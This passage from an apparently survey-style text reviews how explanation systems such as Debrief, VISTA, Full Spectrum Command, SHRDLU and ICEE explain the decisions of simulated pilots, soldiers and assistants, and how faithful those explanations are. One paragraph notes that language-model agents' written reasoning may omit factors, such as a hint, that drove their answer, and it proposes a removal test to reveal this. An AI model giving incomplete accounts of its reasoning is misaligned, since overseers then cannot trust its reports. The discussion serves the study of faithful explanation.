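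The user can then ask why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief gives three reasons: the pilot knew the bogey was hostile, it had identified the bogey electronically, and the E2C had confirmed the identification.

### Remembering the situation

Debrief can replay a decision only if it can recover the facts the pilot had at the time. A programmer first tells it which attributes (named items in the pilot's state, such as a contact's altitude) are relevant to explanations, and how their values can change. The programmer also marks the operators that users may want to ask about, but does not have to tell Debrief how the pilot uses the attributes to make decisions.

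During the mission, Debrief does the following each time the pilot applies a marked operator:

1. It adds the operator to a list of events.
2. It notes every attribute value that has changed since the last event on the list.
3. It builds chunks (Soar's learned rules) that link these changes with the event, after which it can delete the notes from working memory.

To recover a situation, Debrief proposes possible values for each attribute, and the chunks fire to select the value associated with the event. Debrief assembles the selected values into a copy of the pilot's state. Soar saves this result as another chunk, so if the user asks another question about the same event, Debrief can recall the state immediately.

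A typical run produces several hundred of these memory chunks. Johnson considered recording them more efficient than recording the thousands of rule firings in the same run. He also expected the method to work for larger agents, because another researcher had shown that Soar could handle hundreds of thousands of chunks, but he gave no figures for how much time recording took during a mission.

### Removing one fact at a time

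Once Debrief has recovered the state, it looks for the reasons in five steps:

1. It makes a copy of the state and disconnects the pilot from the flight simulator. The pilot no longer receives sensor data, and its commands no longer move an aircraft.
2. It runs the pilot's own rules on the copy and checks that the pilot selects the same operator as before.
3. It removes one attribute and tests the decision again. If the pilot now selects a different operator, Debrief counts the attribute as a reason.
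4. It does the same with the other attributes. If an attribute that matters is an object with attributes of its own, such as the bogey, Debrief tests those too.
5. When a removal leads to a different operator, Debrief looks for the facts behind that operator in the same way, so that it can report the operator as an alternative.

Johnson describes the test in words, but it can also be written as a formula. Let D(s) be the operator that the pilot selects in state s, and let s − a be the same state without attribute a. Then

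a matters in s if D(s − a) ≠ D(s)

and D(s − a) is what the pilot would have done instead.

The check in step 2 is necessary because Debrief records the state only after the pilot has selected an operator, and the operator may already have changed that state. For example, if the pilot fires its last missile, Debrief records that the pilot has none left, and a pilot put back into that state would not fire. In such cases Debrief also recalls the state before the event and looks for a combination of the two states in which the pilot would select the operator.

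Debrief sorts operators into perceptions, conclusions and actions, because a pilot may draw a conclusion before it acts, and this should not count as a different decision. If the user has asked about an action and the pilot first selects an operator that draws a conclusion, Debrief continues the simulation until the pilot selects an action. More precisely, then, D(s) is the first operator of the relevant kind that the pilot selects.

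Removing facts causes two other complications. If Debrief removes the fact that the bogey is hostile, for example, the pilot may work it out again from other facts, so Debrief has to check for deleted attributes that come back. The removal may also leave a state that the pilot's rules can't handle, and the pilot then gets stuck. Soar agents normally reach impasses as they work, so Debrief has to distinguish ordinary impasses from those that indicate a faulty state. Johnson does not explain how it does this.

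Langley and colleagues later credited Johnson's pilots with handling counterfactual queries, which are questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. But in the types of question Johnson describes, users ask why the pilot did something, and Debrief, rather than the user, chooses which facts to remove.

### Why "Employ-Weapons" took only seven simulations

The sentence "I started using my weapons" refers to an operator called Employ-Weapons. The pilot selected it after deciding to intercept the bogey and choosing a path. When Debrief reruns the decision with all the facts in place, the pilot selects Employ-Weapons straight away and the simulation ends. Soar then saves the result as a chunk, which in simplified form states that Employ-Weapons applies during an intercept if:

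- the bogey is the primary threat;
- the pilot knows that it is hostile;
- the rules of engagement allow an attack;
- the pilot has selected its intercept geometry;
- the pilot has contact with the bogey.

These conditions closely resemble the explanation the user wants, because chunking has already left out the pilot's internal steps. But Debrief cannot read them, because a Soar agent cannot inspect its own rules. It has to remove attributes and see whether the chunk still fires.

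Suppose Debrief removes the pilot's fuel level. All the chunk's conditions still hold, so it fires and indicates that Employ-Weapons still applies, without a simulation. If Debrief instead removes the intercept geometry, the chunk no longer matches. Soar reaches an impasse and has to simulate the decision, and this time the pilot selects something else. According to Johnson, nearly every simulation uncovers a fact that matters to the decision, because the chunks rule out most of the facts that don't. Without chunking, Debrief would have to run many simulations, most of them uninformative.

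Grouping attributes by object also reduces the number of tests Debrief needs. The bogey, for example, is a single object in the pilot's state, with its properties beneath it. If removing a whole object makes no difference, Debrief does not need to test that object's properties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state contains 10 objects with 20 properties each, and that only one object matters to the decision. Testing every property would take 200 tests. Testing the objects first takes 10, and testing the properties of the one that matters takes another 20, for a total of 30.

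For Employ-Weapons, Debrief needed seven simulations of altered states, in addition to the initial run with all the facts in place. Two established that the bogey mattered, and five identified which of its properties did. Johnson does not list the seven, and the chunk he prints tests only four properties of the bogey, so it is unclear what the remaining one of the five was for.

Debrief can reuse much of this work. When Debrief finishes analysing a decision, Soar saves one chunk that links the decision to all the facts that mattered, and others that link the alternatives to the situations in which the pilot would choose them. If the user asks about another use of weapons in a similar situation, these chunks fire, and Debrief needs to simulate only what is different. Johnson reported that this made Debrief faster over the course of explaining a single mission, but he left measuring how much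 it would help with the next mission to future experiments.

### Reasons for beliefs

The same test can explain a belief, such as the pilot's belief that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Johnson added this type of question after Navy reserve pilots who tried Debrief often wanted to question the statements in its answers.

Debrief first searches its memory for the most recent earlier state in which the pilot came to hold the belief, and finds the operator the pilot was applying at the time. In this example, the operator is ROE-Achieved ("ROE" stands for rules of engagement). To confirm that this operator produced the belief, Debrief reruns the decision. The pilot selects ROE-Achieved only after Debrief removes the belief from the state, because a pilot that already holds the belief has no need to work it out again. Debrief therefore concludes that ROE-Achieved produced the belief.

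Sometimes the pilot selects the operator even with the belief in place. Debrief then removes the belief and runs the simulation again. If the belief reappears while the pilot is applying the operator, Johnson considers the operator its probable source. In either case, Debrief can then remove other facts to find out what the operator depended on.

The complete program had over 1,700 rules, and Soar added between 500 and 1,000 chunks in a typical session. Debrief could describe or explain 66 types of event in engagements between one fighter and one or two opponents, using a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases. Johnson considered its language its weakest part. Soar programmers divided an agent's tasks into units called problem spaces. Debrief used four of its 13 problem spaces to find reasons, and the others to handle questions, memory, presentation and overall control.

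### Reasons that Debrief can miss

Debrief's main strength is that the pilot's own rules produce the decision in every simulation, so a programmer cannot make the pilot look better by writing a reassuring reply. If Debrief worked with the careless rifleman, who fires without checking the rules of engagement, he would still shoot after it removed the permission to fire from his state. The permission would therefore not appear among his reasons, and the user would see the fault.

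But a reason can also be missing from the list because Debrief failed to find it. Johnson acknowledged that this can happen when an agent acts because something is absent. Suppose a pilot asks the E2C about a contact because the pilot has no identification for it. The state then contains no identification for Debrief to remove. Chunking doesn't solve the problem, because Soar cannot always trace a result back through a condition that requires something to be absent.

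Johnson worked around this by recording the absence explicitly. The programmer gives the contact an identification attribute with the value "unknown" and writes the rule to test for that value. If Debrief removes the attribute, the rule no longer matches, the pilot no longer asks the E2C, and Debrief can report that the identification was unknown. Soar programmers already used this technique to get correct chunks. The technique works only for absences the programmer anticipated.

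The underlying limit still exists in Soar. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the current manual, explains that a chunk can test that a fact is absent if the fact would have belonged to the level above the subgoal. If the fact would have existed only inside the subgoal, chunking ignores the test, because it has no clear way to work out under what conditions the fact would be absent. The chunk may then fire in situations where the original reasoning would have given a different result. Users can make Soar reject such chunks, but some agents would then learn nothing.

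Such a chunk could mislead a program like Debrief. If Debrief removed a fact that mattered, the chunk might still apply and indicate that the decision would stay the same. Debrief would then skip the simulation that could have shown otherwise. Preferences could cause the same problem. For example, a rule may make a pilot prefer firing to moving closer when the enemy is within range. By default, chunks in the current version of Soar leave out the facts behind such a preference, so a chunk might indicate that the pilot would fire even without knowing the range. Johnson does not discuss this case, and chunking has changed a lot since 1994, so it is unclear whether the problem affected Debrief.

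Debrief can also miss reasons when an agent has more than one. Johnson does not discuss this problem either, so the following example is invented. A pilot has a rule to break off its attack if it infers that the enemy has fired a missile, and another rule to break off if it is low on fuel. Both things happen at once:

| Facts in the pilot's state | What the pilot does |
|---|---|
| missile launch and low fuel | breaks off |
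| low fuel only | breaks off |
| missile launch only | breaks off |
| neither | continues the attack |

Each fact is enough on its own to make the pilot break off its attack, so removing either one changes nothing. If a is the missile launch and b is the low fuel, then D(s − a) and D(s − b) are both the same as D(s). Neither fact matters according to the formula, although the pilot would have continued its attack if both had been absent. A user who saw no mention of the missile might conclude that the pilot ignores missile launches, and try to repair a rule that works correctly.

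This assumes that Debrief puts each attribute back before it removes the next, which Johnson does not specify. Otherwise, its answer would depend on the order of the tests. If it removed the missile launch and then the low fuel as well, the pilot would continue its attack and Debrief would report only the fuel as a reason. In the reverse order, it would report only the missile launch.

Debrief could find both reasons by removing facts in pairs as well as singly, but this would take many more tests. With 20 attributes there are 190 pairs, and more than a million combinations of all sizes. A program might need fewer tests if it used the chunks as a clue. If removing a fact stops every existing chunk from matching, and the pilot still makes the same decision in the simulation that follows, the pilot must have reached that decision in another way. The program could then look for a second reason.

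The test also assumes that the pilot always makes the same decision in the same situation. If an agent sometimes chooses at random, it may act differently in a simulation by chance, and Debrief would wrongly attribute the change to the missing fact. To explain such an agent, a program would have to repeat each simulation and compare how often the agent made each choice.

Removing a fact can also reveal less than changing it would. Suppose a pilot fires only at targets within 50 kilometres, and its target is 40 kilometres away. If Debrief removes the distance, the pilot does not fire, so Debrief can report that the distance mattered but not the 50-kilometre limit. To find out whether the pilot would have fired from 60 kilometres, an instructor would need a simulation with that distance, but Johnson describes only removing facts.

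Debrief also cannot explain why a rule is sensible. For example, a user may want to know why the pilot needed confirmation from the E2C when it had already identified the bogey electronically. Debrief can show that the confirmation affected the decision, but not why the rule requires it. Someone would have to write down the reason, as in XPLAIN or Herbal.

### Objections from later researchers

Core and colleagues, who built a later explanation system, wanted one that they could connect to different simulators. They objected that Debrief was specific to the AI system controlling its pilots and not directly applicable to others. Johnson, however, had claimed that his techniques were not specific to Soar and only took advantage of some of its features. Soar's explicit problem spaces made the pilot's decisions easy to monitor, its rules made it easy to add explanation to an existing agent, and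 its learning allowed Debrief to reuse earlier results.

These claims are compatible because Johnson was writing about the method, while Core and colleagues were writing about the program. The method could work with any agent whose state a program can save, restore and alter, provided the agent can make a decision without acting on it. The Debrief program consisted of Soar rules and stored its memories as Soar chunks, so using the method with a different kind of agent would mean writing a new program. Without something like chunking, that program would also have to run many more simulations.

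Moving Debrief to another Soar agent should take less work. A programmer would need to describe the new agent's working memory and mark the operators that users might ask about. Johnson planned to try this with REACT, an assistant for the people who run NASA's Deep Space Network ground stations, but in 1994 he had results only from TacAir-Soar.

Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, in *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006), also objected that Debrief was tightly coupled to the agent, and added that it hindered the agent's performance. They accepted that building explanation into the agent gave direct access to its reasoning, but they put explanation in a separate program, which left it a step removed from the agent's decisions.

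A slowdown is plausible, but they gave no measurements of it, and Johnson gave none that would refute it. Debrief runs its simulations after an engagement, when it answers questions, so any slowdown in flight must come from recording events and from having more chunks to match. TacAir-Soar's builders wanted the pilots' memory to add as little processing as possible during a mission, but Soar researchers had found that some chunks take so much computation to match that they slow an agent down.

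*Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, 2010) makes a different objection, that Debrief works out what an agent's beliefs must have been without access to its actual beliefs. This doesn't fit Johnson's description very well. Debrief recorded changes in the pilot's state during the mission, including changes in beliefs that the programmer had listed as relevant, and used those records to rebuild the state.

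The objection is stronger when the records are inadequate. Debrief has no record of a belief that is not among the listed attributes. If an operator changed the state before Debrief could record it, Debrief has to construct a state in which the pilot would have made the same decision. The pilot may never have been in exactly that state, and the reasons Debrief finds there may differ from the pilot's.

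## Explanation by a separate program that reads the agent's log

Debrief was closely tied to the agent it explained. Other researchers had the agent write a log, which a separate program used to explain the agent's decisions. The agent then has less to do during a mission, and one explanation program can in principle serve agents of different designs. But the separate program doesn't make the decisions it explains, so its account may differ from what happened inside the agent.

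### REX and reconstructed explanations

The idea came from work on expert systems, which are advice programs such as MYCIN. In *Reconstructive Explanation*, Wick and Thompson observed that existing explanations were little more than a trace of a system's steps, so they suited the engineers who maintained the system far better than the people who used it. They argued that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. On this view, explaining a solution is a separate problem from finding it, and may require additional knowledge.

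Their prototype, REX, worked on this principle. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe its operation, which has four steps:

1. The expert system solves the problem and produces a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter determines which clues to pass on.
3. The explanation program searches its own knowledge of the field for concepts that justify those clues.
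4. Another part of the program puts the result into English.

For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but the rule left out the reason, which is that the drug blackens developing teeth. A program like REX could use the rule as a clue and add the reason from its own knowledge.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguished the line of reasoning, which the expert system follows, from the line of explanation, which the explanation program puts together afterwards. He compared this with human experts, who cannot remember many details of how they solved a problem and so combine what they do remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. Wick thought this freedom might be part of the reason why human explanations are so good. He also suggested that if an expert system's strategy was too complicated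 for a user, the explanation could describe a simpler one that the system had not used.

Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, asked whether such an explanation deceives the user. They had built a tool called RIETO, which explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe without looking at how the planning program arrived at them. If the user asks why a plan specifies a certain cutting speed, RIETO searches the knowledge base for a rule that meets four criteria:

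- Its conclusion concerns cutting speed.
- Its conditions hold for this workpiece and machine.
- Its conclusion agrees with the plan, including any other values the rule mentions.
- It fits the case more closely than the other candidates.

Kühn and Birk based this on a definition from the philosophy of science. To explain a fact E, one needs a set of general rules T and a set of particular facts A such that

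T ∪ A ⇒ E

The rules and facts together imply E. The explanation should also contain nothing superfluous, and it must not include E itself. This definition doesn't require the planning program to have used T to arrive at E.

Kühn and Birk accepted that developers need a real trace, because they have to check that the program uses its knowledge correctly. They thought users mainly need to know whether the plan is good, and that an independent explanation is better for this because it can reveal faults in the plan. When every applicable rule recommends a cutting speed different from the plan's, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the plan's speed and lists those rules.

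This is a reasonable defence for a plan that someone can judge on its merits before cutting any metal. It is weaker for an agent that will act in situations nobody has seen yet. A program of this kind could find that the rules of engagement allowed the careless rifleman's shot and give that as the reason for it, even though the rifleman never checked them.

### Full Spectrum Command's five questions

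Full Spectrum Command is a training game in which the player, as a US Army captain, commands a light infantry company of about 120 soldiers in urban combat. The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California developed it with Quicksilver Software, a commercial game company. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) explains that the player gives orders to platoons and the game's software works out what each soldier should do.

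If a player orders a platoon to clear a building, the software assigns one squad to secure the perimeter and the others to assault the building. It then divides the assault into floors, the floors into rooms, and each room into movements for individual soldiers. Meanwhile, a faster part of the software handles immediate reactions, such as returning fire. Several decisions therefore separate a soldier's movement from the player's order. Van Lent and his co-authors worried that players would feel their orders had little effect, or would blame the software for failures that their own orders had caused.

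During the mission, the software writes five types of record to a log:

- a shot, with the weapon, the range, the chance of a hit and the effect on the target;
- the creation of a unit, with its purpose, size, leader and task;
- a change to a unit, such as a new formation;
- the assignment of a task, with the larger task it belongs to;
- a change in a task's status, such as its completion.

A mission lasts 30 minutes to two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of these records. Afterwards the explanation system reads them, compiles statistics on casualties and ammunition, and marks key events, such as a unit's first contact with the enemy, on a timeline. The player can replay any part of the mission, click on a friendly soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about the soldier's platoon.

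| Question about the platoon | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| What is its mission? | its current task and the subtasks at the next level down |
| What is its mission status? | whether the task and each subtask are active, waiting or complete |
| How is it organised? | its squads and the number of soldiers in each |
| How many soldiers does it have? | the total, with the numbers killed and wounded |
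| What is its ammunition status? | green, red or black for each type of weapon (red means that over 75 per cent has gone, black that none is left) |

Each question has an answer template, which the system fills in with details from the log. Because players choose from a fixed menu, they can ask only questions the system can answer. Like Debrief, the system can recover the situation at any point in the mission, but it does not rerun decisions.

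None of the five questions lets a player ask why. A player who sees a squad waiting outside a building can learn that its assault task is "waiting" and that another squad's perimeter task is "active", but has to work out that the assault squad is waiting for the perimeter to be secure.

Core and colleagues, including van Lent, say the term "explainable artificial intelligence" (XAI) originated in this project. The term at first covered summarising the game and flagging its key events as well as explaining behaviour.

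### One explanation program for several simulators

The Institute designed its next explanation system to work with more than one simulator. The team first connected it to the OneSAF Objective System, a tactical military simulation, and then to the Virtual Humans, the simulation with the doctor. The system copies the simulator's logs into a relational database, a set of linked tables that a program can search. The team chose a database because tactical simulations produce a lot of data. OneSAF, for example, records the values of its variables about once a second.

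The user chooses a simulated person, a moment and a question from a menu. The system represents each question as a logical form, a data structure that contains the question's meaning without its wording. For "What is your negotiation stance?", the logical form specifies the property (negotiation stance), the person who has it (the doctor), the other party (the captain), the time (CURRENT) and an unknown value, *x*. A second structure describes the search for *x*. The system translates this structure into a database query and puts the result into an English sentence.

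When the user asks the question, the system replaces CURRENT with the line of the conversation under discussion, so the developers don't need a separate question for every line. Similarly, "Why did the negotiation fail?" and "Why are you avoiding the negotiation?" share one logical form, in which the doctor's stance is the variable. The Virtual Humans had 110 questions. The system generates their wording, so the developers could rephrase them without rewriting each one.

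A log of events is not enough to answer most "why" questions. Core and colleagues give the example of soldiers who throw a grenade into a room before they enter it. If the simulation contains only a fixed procedure in which the grenade comes before the entry, an explanation program can report the order of the steps but not the purpose of the grenade. It also needs the goal of each action, its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects. The team identified three ways to import this information:

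| Method | Best suited to | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic import | plans | The simulation must already state goals, preconditions and effects. | Explanations are reliable and easy to maintain. |
| Semi-automatic import | if-then rules | Someone has to find and label the goals, preconditions and effects in the rules. | It requires less of the simulation than automatic import, and is easier to maintain than a description written by hand. |
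| Writing the description by hand | procedures in ordinary program code | An expert has to supply any missing goals, preconditions and effects, and someone has to copy every later change. | It works however the simulation represents behaviour. |

The conditions in a rule need labels because they serve different purposes. A rule for firing a weapon might require that the soldier has ammunition, that no friendly soldier is in the way, and that the rule has not already run. The first condition is a precondition, the second gives a reason to abort, and the third is internal bookkeeping. Clancey had found the same mixture in MYCIN's rules. Once a person has labelled the conditions, the program can import the rule without the bookkeeping.

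The doctor's physical actions, such as treating patients, already had preconditions and effects. His side of the negotiation depended on hundreds of Soar rules, and the team covered only the ones about trust. They linked these rules to English paraphrases that people had written in advance.

In a sample session, a student playing the captain asks the doctor to move his clinic, then admits that the army is going to attack. The doctor ends the conversation. Afterwards, the student asks about the doctor's negotiation stance, and he replies that the negotiation is over and he refuses to move. This answer adds the question of why the negotiation failed to the menu. The doctor replies that he no longer trusted the captain. When questioned further, he says his solidarity with the captain (his sense that they share goals) decreased because the captain was committing to something the doctor did not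 want. The student can trace the failure to the remark about the attack.

The system could explain only what a simulator made available. For the OneSAF version, the team entered some of the log and scenario data by hand, and would have had to repeat part of this work for every new run.

### How VISTA answers a question

VISTA is a toolkit for displaying what an agent is doing. Taylor and colleagues extended it to explain a TacAir-Soar pilot's interceptions. They called the pilot the "performing agent" and the question-answering program the "explanation agent". The explanation agent has no direct access to the pilot's decisions or knowledge, so it must reconstruct the situation from a trace of the pilot's behaviour.

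Taylor and colleagues decided that a trace was not enough for the questions people ask. They based this on a study of an earlier version of the display and on the psychology of question-answering, from which they took seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Causal antecedent | Why did you fire your missile? |
| Goal orientation | What is the purpose of the get-missile-LAR goal? |
| Enablement | How were you able to fire the missile? |
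| Expectational | Why didn't you fire your missile? |
| Concept completion | Where is the enemy contact? |
| Quantification | How many missiles do you have? |
| Feature specification | What is the range of the missile? |

A trace may contain the position of the enemy or the number of missiles left. Domain knowledge consists of general facts about air combat, such as the range of a type of missile. Design knowledge describes how the pilot's builders organised its goals and why. For example, it includes the preconditions for an interception and the fact that "intercept" serves the larger goal "execute-mission". VISTA also has knowledge of what is on the screen and how to present an explanation.

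Suppose, in an invented example, that a pilot continues its patrol after its radar picks up an enemy aircraft, and the user wants to know why it isn't intercepting. VISTA could answer as follows:

1. The user pauses the replay at that moment and clicks on the pilot's current goal, "patrol". VISTA accepts questions only about the moment on the screen, so a user who wants to ask about an earlier decision has to rewind.
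2. Because the user has selected a goal, the explanation agent prepares a summary that covers the goal's purpose, the preconditions that led the pilot to adopt it, and the alternatives.
3. It finds "intercept" among the alternatives in its design knowledge, with the precondition that the enemy aircraft must meet the commit criteria (the conditions for leaving the patrol to attack).
4. It checks the trace and finds that the aircraft is flying away from the airfield, so it does not meet the criteria.
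5. It draws up a plan for presenting the answer, which specifies the text and any links. VISTA then displays a page explaining that the pilot is not intercepting because the aircraft does not meet the commit criteria. The user can click on a link to highlight the aircraft on the radar display.

Taylor and colleagues describe the sources of knowledge and the contents of the summary, but not exactly how the program compares the preconditions with the trace. Steps 3 and 4 are therefore a plausible reading of their design.

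Unlike Debrief, the explanation agent can answer this question without running the pilot again. It also explains the run that the user watched, which is useful because small differences in timing made a pilot's behaviour in the military simulation very hard to reproduce.

### When the explanation no longer matches the agent

The answer about the commit criteria is faithful only if the preconditions in the design knowledge match those the pilot's rules test. Suppose a programmer adds a rule that stops the pilot from beginning an interception when it is low on fuel, but forgets to update the design knowledge. An enemy aircraft then meets the commit criteria, but the pilot is low on fuel and stays on patrol. When the user asks why, the explanation agent finds that every precondition in the design knowledge was met, so it cannot give the reason.

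The user would at least notice that something was missing. If the enemy aircraft were also flying away, the explanation agent would mention only the commit criteria, and the user would have no reason to suspect that the explanation was incomplete. Debrief is less prone to this problem because its simulations use the pilot's current rules.

Core and colleagues found the same risk in earlier work on expert systems. Programmers sometimes wrote special routines to explain features that the knowledge base did not cover. If someone changed a feature without updating its routine, the routine's explanations could become wrong. Automatic import reduces this risk if someone repeats the import after each change. Labels on rules can also become outdated, but a programmer who edits a rule will see the label next to it.

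Even an accurate list of preconditions may not explain a Soar pilot's choice. The pilot may have met all the preconditions for intercepting and still have preferred another operator. To explain that choice, the explanation program would also need access to the pilot's preferences.

In Full Spectrum Command, the software had no reason for some of its behaviour. Its knowledge about clearing a building specified that a platoon must secure the perimeter before the assault, but not why, so the explanation system could not answer a player who asked. A designer could have written a reason, such as keeping enemy soldiers from escaping. That might have taught players good tactics, but the reason would have been the designer's, because the software would have secured the perimeter even if nobody had been inside.

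Van Lent and colleagues considered adding reasons to every task, but thought this would be unwieldy because developers would have to write or revise them whenever they changed a task. They preferred an approach like XPLAIN's, in which an automatic planner would work out the behaviour from the basic principles of the field. In 2004 they left this for future work.

Early versions of Full Spectrum Command could also explain what squads and fire teams (groups of four soldiers) were doing. The designers later removed these explanations because a company commander should concentrate on platoons, and because the explanations revealed departures from Army doctrine that people could not see by watching the soldiers. The software departed from doctrine in places because the experts could not agree on how to interpret it and because development time was short.

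The explanations had therefore exposed faults that observers would have missed, as Core and colleagues hoped they would in the case of the rifleman. Trainees might have learned the wrong procedure from them, which was a reason to withhold them from trainees. But removing the explanations did not correct the behaviour, and it made the departures from doctrine harder for anyone else to find. Even if every platoon-level answer was accurate, an instructor could still think that the soldiers followed doctrine throughout.

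A tester could check a separate program's explanation by changing the factor it names and running the agent again. If VISTA attributed a pilot's decision to the commit criteria, the tester could repeat the situation with an aircraft that met the criteria and see whether the pilot intercepted it. This would combine the convenience of a log with Debrief's main strength. None of the three projects reported such a test.

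Agents built on large language models pose a similar problem. Many write out their reasoning in English before they act, and readers may mistake this text for a log of the decision. The model generates the text in the same way as its other output, and may leave out something that affected the decision. The same kind of test can reveal such an omission. If a model changes its answer when someone removes a hint from its instructions, and its written reasoning never mentioned the hint, the reasoning was an incomplete account of the decision.

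## Explanation from goals, beliefs and plans

An agent that keeps its goals in an explicit tree has a record of what each action is for. A program can answer "why did you do that?" by reading the tree, whereas Debrief reran the decision. The program doesn't need a separate description of the agent, which could go out of date, because the agent acts on the same tree.

### SHRDLU's answers

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT, was one of the earliest programs to explain itself in this way. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes it as a simulated robot with a hand and an eye. It moves toy blocks around a table on a display screen, and users type commands and questions to it in English.

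In Winograd's sample conversation, SHRDLU picks up a green pyramid while building a stack, and the user later asks why. According to *Winograd's SHRDLU*, an annotated transcript, the program answers that it did so to get rid of the pyramid. When the user keeps asking why, SHRDLU answers that it got rid of the pyramid to clear the red cube, and cleared the cube to put it on a large green one. It did that to build the stack, which the user had asked for. Each "why" moves the answer one level up the tree of goals, until it reaches the user's command.

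MYCIN's WHY command also climbed a tree, but it started from the question the program was currently asking, whereas SHRDLU started from a past action and so needed a memory of events. Near the end of the conversation, the user asks why SHRDLU dropped a certain block. SHRDLU has no record of dropping any block, and replies that it can't explain a non-existent event. This reply is reliable only because SHRDLU's record of its own actions is complete.

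SHRDLU's reasons in this exchange are all goals. Goals can explain much of what a program does in a world where blocks stay put until the program moves them. In a changing world, an agent's actions also depend on what it believes at the time. Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky designed the Procedural Reasoning System for such a world in the 1980s at SRI International, a research institute in California, and it became the ancestor of BDI agents. A program that explains a BDI agent can cite beliefs as well as goals, so it has to choose which to cite.

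### Choosing a reason from a goal tree

Harbers and colleagues proposed rules for making this choice. They built virtual characters for training exercises, including firefighters, and gave each character a tree of goals with actions at the bottom. Each subgoal or action can have a condition that the character must believe before adopting it. A goal has one of four relations to the items below it:

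- *all*: the character must achieve all of them.
- *seq*: it must achieve all of them in a fixed order.
- *one*: it must achieve exactly one of them.
- *if*: it must achieve an item only when it has certain beliefs.

Here is a small invented tree for a firefighter:

- **Deal with the fire** (*seq*)
  - **Get ready** (*all*), if the crew has arrived
    - put on breathing apparatus, if there is smoke
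    - connect the hose, if there is a hydrant nearby
  - **Get inside** (*one*), if the crew is ready
    - go in by the front door, if the door is clear
    - climb through the back window, if the window is open
  - **Make the house safe** (*if*), if the crew is inside
    - spray water, if there are flames
    - turn off the gas, if the house has a gas supply

Suppose a trainee asks why the firefighter connected the hose. Harbers and colleagues considered five types of answer:

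| Type | What it names | The firefighter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| G+1 | the goal directly above the action | I wanted to get ready. |
| G+2 | the goal two levels above | I wanted to deal with the fire. |
| B+1 | the belief that allowed the action | There was a hydrant nearby. |
| B+2 | the belief that allowed the goal above it | The crew had arrived. |
| Gnext | the goal or action that comes next | I wanted to get inside. |

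SHRDLU first answered each "why" with a G+1 explanation. Harbers and colleagues recommended combining G+1 with B+1, with two exceptions. They based this on three small user studies, which they did not consider conclusive.

One exception is an action under an *all* goal that is itself a step in a sequence. The explanation should then add Gnext, so the firefighter would say that there was a hydrant nearby and that it wanted to get ready and then get inside. The other exception is an action under a *one* goal, where G+1 tends to be uninformative. If the firefighter says it climbed through the window because it wanted to get inside, the trainee learns nothing new. The explanation should use G+2 instead, which gives "the back window was open and I wanted to deal with the fire".

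These answers depend on how the designer drew the tree, and two trees can produce the same behaviour but different explanations. Suppose the firefighter always connects the hose last when it gets ready. The designer could move this action out of "get ready" into a separate step between "get ready" and "get inside". The firefighter would do the same things in the same order, but its G+1 answer for connecting the hose would change from getting ready to dealing with the fire. Watching the firefighter could not show which tree was better, so Harbers and colleagues advised designers to structure trees carefully and use only meaningful goals and beliefs.

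They also suggested adding background beliefs that the character always holds. For example, the designer could add "smoke is poisonous" to the conditions for putting on breathing apparatus. This would make the explanation more informative for the trainee without changing the firefighter's behaviour, but it would also make it less clear whether the explanation was faithful. The firefighter does check the belief, and it would count as a reason under a test like Debrief's, because the firefighter would not put on the apparatus without that belief. But in practice the firefighter always holds the belief, so it never affects what the firefighter does.

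### ICEE and the office assistant

The firefighter's explanations follow from an action's position in a fixed tree. An assistant that carries out long tasks and learns new procedures has to answer more kinds of questions. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* describes ICEE, a system that McGuinness, Glass and colleagues built in 2007 for such an assistant, called CALO. CALO combined work from 22 organisations and ran its tasks on SPARK, a BDI system from SRI. Some of its procedures came from people, and others were partly or completely learned.

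In their example, CALO has to buy a laptop. It must obtain three quotes, get a signature on an approval form, and then send the order to the purchasing department. ICEE needed three kinds of information about such a task:

- Information about the procedure itself, which stays much the same from one run to the next. This includes who wrote the procedure or how CALO learned it.
- Information about the current run, such as when a step began, which conditions it has met, and what CALO has already finished.
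- Information about what CALO expects to do next, and about the alternatives at decisions it has already made.

A program called a wrapper collected this information from SPARK. It started with CALO's current intentions and traced each one back through the decisions behind it, identifying the procedure that had led to it and the conditions that procedure had met. It stored the results in a database whose format did not depend on SPARK. To explain an agent that ran on a different system, developers would in principle need to write only a new wrapper.

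From the database, ICEE built a justification in the form of a proof. The conclusion was that CALO was currently carrying out a certain task, and it rested on three supporting claims. If CALO were waiting for approval of the laptop, they might be:

| Claim | What it establishes | In the laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The task serves a goal that the user knows about. | CALO needs approval in order to buy the laptop. |
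| Applicability | The conditions for starting the task were met. | CALO had obtained three quotes. |
| Termination | A condition for ending the task has not been met. | Nobody has signed the form. |

McGuinness and colleagues considered termination a new issue for explanation. It matters for tasks that take days, because a user may understand why CALO asked for approval and still want to know why it hasn't moved on. They noted that Debrief's method resembled their treatment of the conditions for starting a task but did not cover relevance or termination.

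ICEE presented only part of the proof. It had one or more strategies for each type of question and chose between them based on the system's state, earlier exchanges with the user, and a user model, which at that stage contained only preferences. If the user asked why CALO was getting approval, ICEE might choose the simplest strategy and name the larger task, as SHRDLU would have done. It then suggested further questions, such as why CALO had not finished or what sources it had used. The user could ask these to see the parts of the proof that ICEE had left out.

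ICEE could also show users where a learned procedure came from, which they could not see from a goal tree alone. This gave them some basis for deciding whether to trust the procedure, but it did not establish that CALO had learned the right thing. By 2007, McGuinness and colleagues had included only a limited number of strategies, and they left explaining conflicts and failures for later.

### Tracing a decision back through a run

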